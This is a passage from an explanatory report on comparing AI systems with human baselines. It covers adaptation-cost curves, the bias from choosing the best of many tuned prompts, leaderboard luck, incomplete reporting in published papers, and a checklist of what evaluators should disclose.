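| Spent on adaptation | AI's score |
|---|---|
| $0 | 40% |
| $300 | 50% |
| $2,000 | 68% |
| $8,000 | 80% |
| $20,000 | 85% |

This curve shows that the AI catches up with the trained people at $8,000, and that the last $12,000 buys only 5 more points. Another AI could have the same first and last scores but reach 80 per cent after $300 of adaptation, which would make it a much better buy. An insurer that saw only those two scores couldn't tell the AIs apart. Ideally the evaluator would plot a curve for the people too, since ten hours is as arbitrary a stopping point as $20,000.

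The insurer can use the curve to compare the two sides at equal cost. Say it pays people $30 an hour and each claim takes them half an hour. Training a person then costs $300 and each claim costs $15, while the AI costs $1 a claim to run. The table shows how much adaptation the insurer could buy with the money it would otherwise spend on a trained person:

| Number of claims | Cost of a trained person | Left for adapting the AI | AI's score | Person's score |
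|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $450 | $440 | Just over 50% | 80% |
| 100 | $1,800 | $1,700 | About 65% | 80% |
| 550 | $8,550 | $8,000 | 80% | 80% |
| 2,000 | $30,300 | $28,300 | At least 85% | 80% |

For 100 claims, the person is clearly better value. For 2,000, the AI is more accurate and the insurer has $8,300 left over. The AI is no more capable in the last row than in the others, but the insurer can spread the cost of preparing it over more claims. The insurer can do this only while the claims stay similar. If it rewrote its rules after every 100 claims and the engineers had to start again each time, it would do better to keep using people.

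Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose reporting a curve like this for automatic prompt tuning. For each tuning budget, it gives the accuracy to expect on new questions. They tried the idea on 11 open models, and these are three of their results on hard multiple-choice maths questions:

| Tokens spent on tuning | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 | Yi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
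| None | 24.9% | 22.2% | 19.6% |
| 0.5 million | 28.3% | 23.0% | 16.1% |
| 1.5 million | 29.0% | 25.1% | 19.3% |
| 3 million | 29.4% | 25.1% | 19.3% |
| 6.5 million | 30.2% | 25.2% | 19.3% |

Qwen was still improving at the largest budget, while Llama gained almost nothing after 1.5 million tokens. Yi never got back to its untuned score, but that may be misleading because these scores are close to an average over the prompts on the tuner's final shortlist. The method gives those prompts nearly equal weight, even when one is 10 points better than another, so someone who used only the best prompt might have done better.

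### The best of twenty prompts

Engineers usually adapt a system by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best. If they then report the score they used to choose it, that score will tend to be too high.

Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, and each would get 50 per cent right on an unlimited supply of questions. On a test of 100 questions, luck moves each prompt's score up or down, with a standard error of

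√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 points.

If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest-scoring of the 20 will on average score about 1.87 standard errors above the true figure. It will therefore appear to score about 59 per cent, 9 points too high. With four prompts instead of 20, the excess would be about 5 points, so readers need to know how many prompts the engineers tried.

This could easily reverse the result in the insurance example. If the adapted AI's true accuracy were 80 per cent, the same as the trained people's, the best of 20 versions would still score about 7 points higher on 100 claims.

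In practice the errors are rarely independent, because engineers usually test every prompt on the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together. Shared luck doesn't help one prompt beat another, so picking the winner selects only for the luck that differs between prompts. If the correlation between any two prompts' errors is 0.75, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75), or one half, which reduces it to between 4 and 5 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports a related effect in image recognition, where models were so alike that researchers could reuse a test set for longer before its scores became misleading.

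The engineers can prevent this problem by choosing a prompt on one set of practice questions and then scoring only the winner on a separate set. Its good luck on the first set doesn't carry over, so on average it scores its true 50 per cent. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that keeping the sets separate matters even though a new prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, because the bias comes from choosing the prompt, not from the model learning the answers.

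The International Network suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, plus a handful for early experiments. It adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. In the example, if the engineers reserve 25 of their 100 questions for the final score, that score has a standard error of 10 points. It will be right on average, but its error will often be as large as that of the score it replaced. To reduce the standard error to 5 points, they would need 100 questions for the final test alone.

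Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the bias in small Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored better. With 16 questions for choosing between versions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 separate ones. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, the prompt tuner from the AIME experiment, and found that its scores on 16 practice questions overstated the improvement by as much as 26 points. The AIME result avoids this bias because the 2025 exam wasn't used in the tuning.

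Luck inflates the top scores on a leaderboard even if nobody has tuned anything, because a ranking by score favours lucky systems. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the leading scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two systems shared first place with 79.2 per cent, which was probably about 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 rises in that test's record in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the questions private doesn't remove this kind of luck. A leading system that beats a human baseline by half a point may therefore not be better than people.

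### What published papers leave out

Readers can allow for these problems only if a report describes what the evaluator did. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked how often academic papers do this. They searched a research database for papers about language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 records. Of these, 18,574 tested a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming, and gave a numerical result. A DeepSeek model read every title and abstract, and the full text where available (4,766 papers). Two people coded a sample to check the model's work.

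| What the full text stated | Share of papers to which it applied |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Reasoning mode on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Use of tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

The last figure is less bad than it sounds, because a single omission makes a paper incomplete. A researcher who gave the model no tools may not have thought to mention it, but a reader can't distinguish that paper from one where the model had tools and the researcher forgot to say so. Reporting has improved a little, with the share of papers giving every setting rising from 0.6 per cent in 2023 to 3 per cent in 2026.

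Some papers don't identify which model they tested. The audit recorded the best model tested as GPT-3.5 or older in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, but only 174 of those 810 named such a model. Most of the rest said "ChatGPT" without giving a version. Even so, 52.5 per cent of all the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

Papers in leading medical journals do better on some points. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier check of 159 such papers, which found that 96.9 per cent gave the model version and 49.1 per cent gave the exact prompt. AI companies' reports have gaps too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three developers with the *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard. The developers reported many of the standard's details inconsistently, and all three omitted the same few.

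The audit's best-known result is that the best model in the typical paper was 10.45 points behind the best public model of the time on an index of general capability from Epoch AI, a research group. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same index. But most papers didn't date their tests, so the researchers assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. The typical gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers in this analysis that gave a date. Those papers may be unusually careful in other ways, so the true figure for the rest is uncertain. The audit also can't show that any paper's conclusion was wrong, because nobody repeated the tests with newer models or better settings.

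### Four remedies

Giving every model the same fine-tuning, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, works well for comparing open models. But outsiders can rarely fine-tune commercial models this way, and the fine-tuned models may be unlike any that customers use. If the models were compared with people, the people would need practice too.

A fixed budget is easier to apply to commercial models. Zhang and colleagues compare systems that have used equal numbers of tokens, but an employer would care more about dollars, and the two comparisons can rank systems differently. A budget also covers only the evaluator's spending, so it doesn't account for the advantage a model has if its developer has already spent millions of dollars training it on similar tasks.

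Testing under two labelled conditions, as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses, requires little more than a second run. Two scores give less information than a full curve, but they still show how much the result depends on the allowance. The weakness is that people tend to quote whichever score suits them and leave out the label.

Fixing the rules in advance stops evaluators from picking the allowance that gives the answer they want. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve the experiment plan, and even a draft report, before starting work with the model. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to use GPT-5.4-mini to read the papers but switched to DeepSeek's model, partly because it was cheaper. Because they had registered their plan, readers can see that change and that one of their three main predictions failed. But a clear rule can still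 be a bad one. For example, the forecasting question excludes most language models because they have seen too many SAT exams.

An outside body can enforce some of these rules. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a new programme in which the American standards agency tests volunteers' models on data the volunteers can't see. This prevents developers from tuning on the test items, but companies that expect a poor result don't have to volunteer.

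For most comparisons with people, the best choice is probably two labelled conditions, with rules fixed in advance and separate items for tuning. An evaluator advising a buyer should add a fixed dollar budget. Equal fine-tuning is more useful to researchers who want to know why one model does better than another.

### What to disclose

About the AI, a report should give:

- the exact model version and the date of the test
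- the instructions, demonstrations, tools and harness
- the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing between them
- any fine-tuning, and any known training on the test task
- the number of versions tried, and whether the tuning items were separate from the test items
- the cost of the adaptation and of running the test

About the people, it should give:

- how many took part, how the evaluator recruited them and what experience they had
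- their instructions, practice and feedback
- their time limit, pay and tools
- how the evaluator turned their results into a single baseline
- any differences between their test and the AI's

If there is no human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to explain why. Cost, the law and safety can all be good reasons.

Most of the list takes only the time needed to write it down. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist and estimate that its three most important items would take about two sentences. These are the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and whether the paper claims to describe the best AI available or only a particular class of model. (Their separate guide to the checklist treats the test date as more important than the last two, and they haven't yet reconciled the versions.) The main expense is extra test runs and human participants. Gringras and Salahshoor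 suggest that funders pay for access to the best models, since academics may otherwise test older, cheaper ones. A team that can't afford a full curve can still test two conditions.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, because competitors could copy a harness or a set of training problems. Publishing a detailed method for eliciting a dangerous capability could also help people misuse it. But readers can judge whether a comparison was fair without being able to reproduce the system. A company could say that it fine-tuned a model on roughly 100,000 similar problems without publishing any of them, and could round the cost to the nearest power of ten. An outside evaluator who had agreed to keep the details secret could check the description.

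At a minimum, readers need the exact model version, its score with default settings, its score after adaptation, the type and rough cost of that adaptation, and a statement that the final test contained none of the tuning items. They also need the human participants' score, experience, practice, time limit and tools. The insurer could report nearly all of this in two sentences: "The named version of the model scored 40 per cent with instructions only, and 85 per cent on new claims after about $20,000 of prompt tuning and fine-tuning on old ones. Office staff with no experience of the rules scored 60 per cent untrained and 80 per cent after ten hours of practice, with half an hour per claim and no AI tools."
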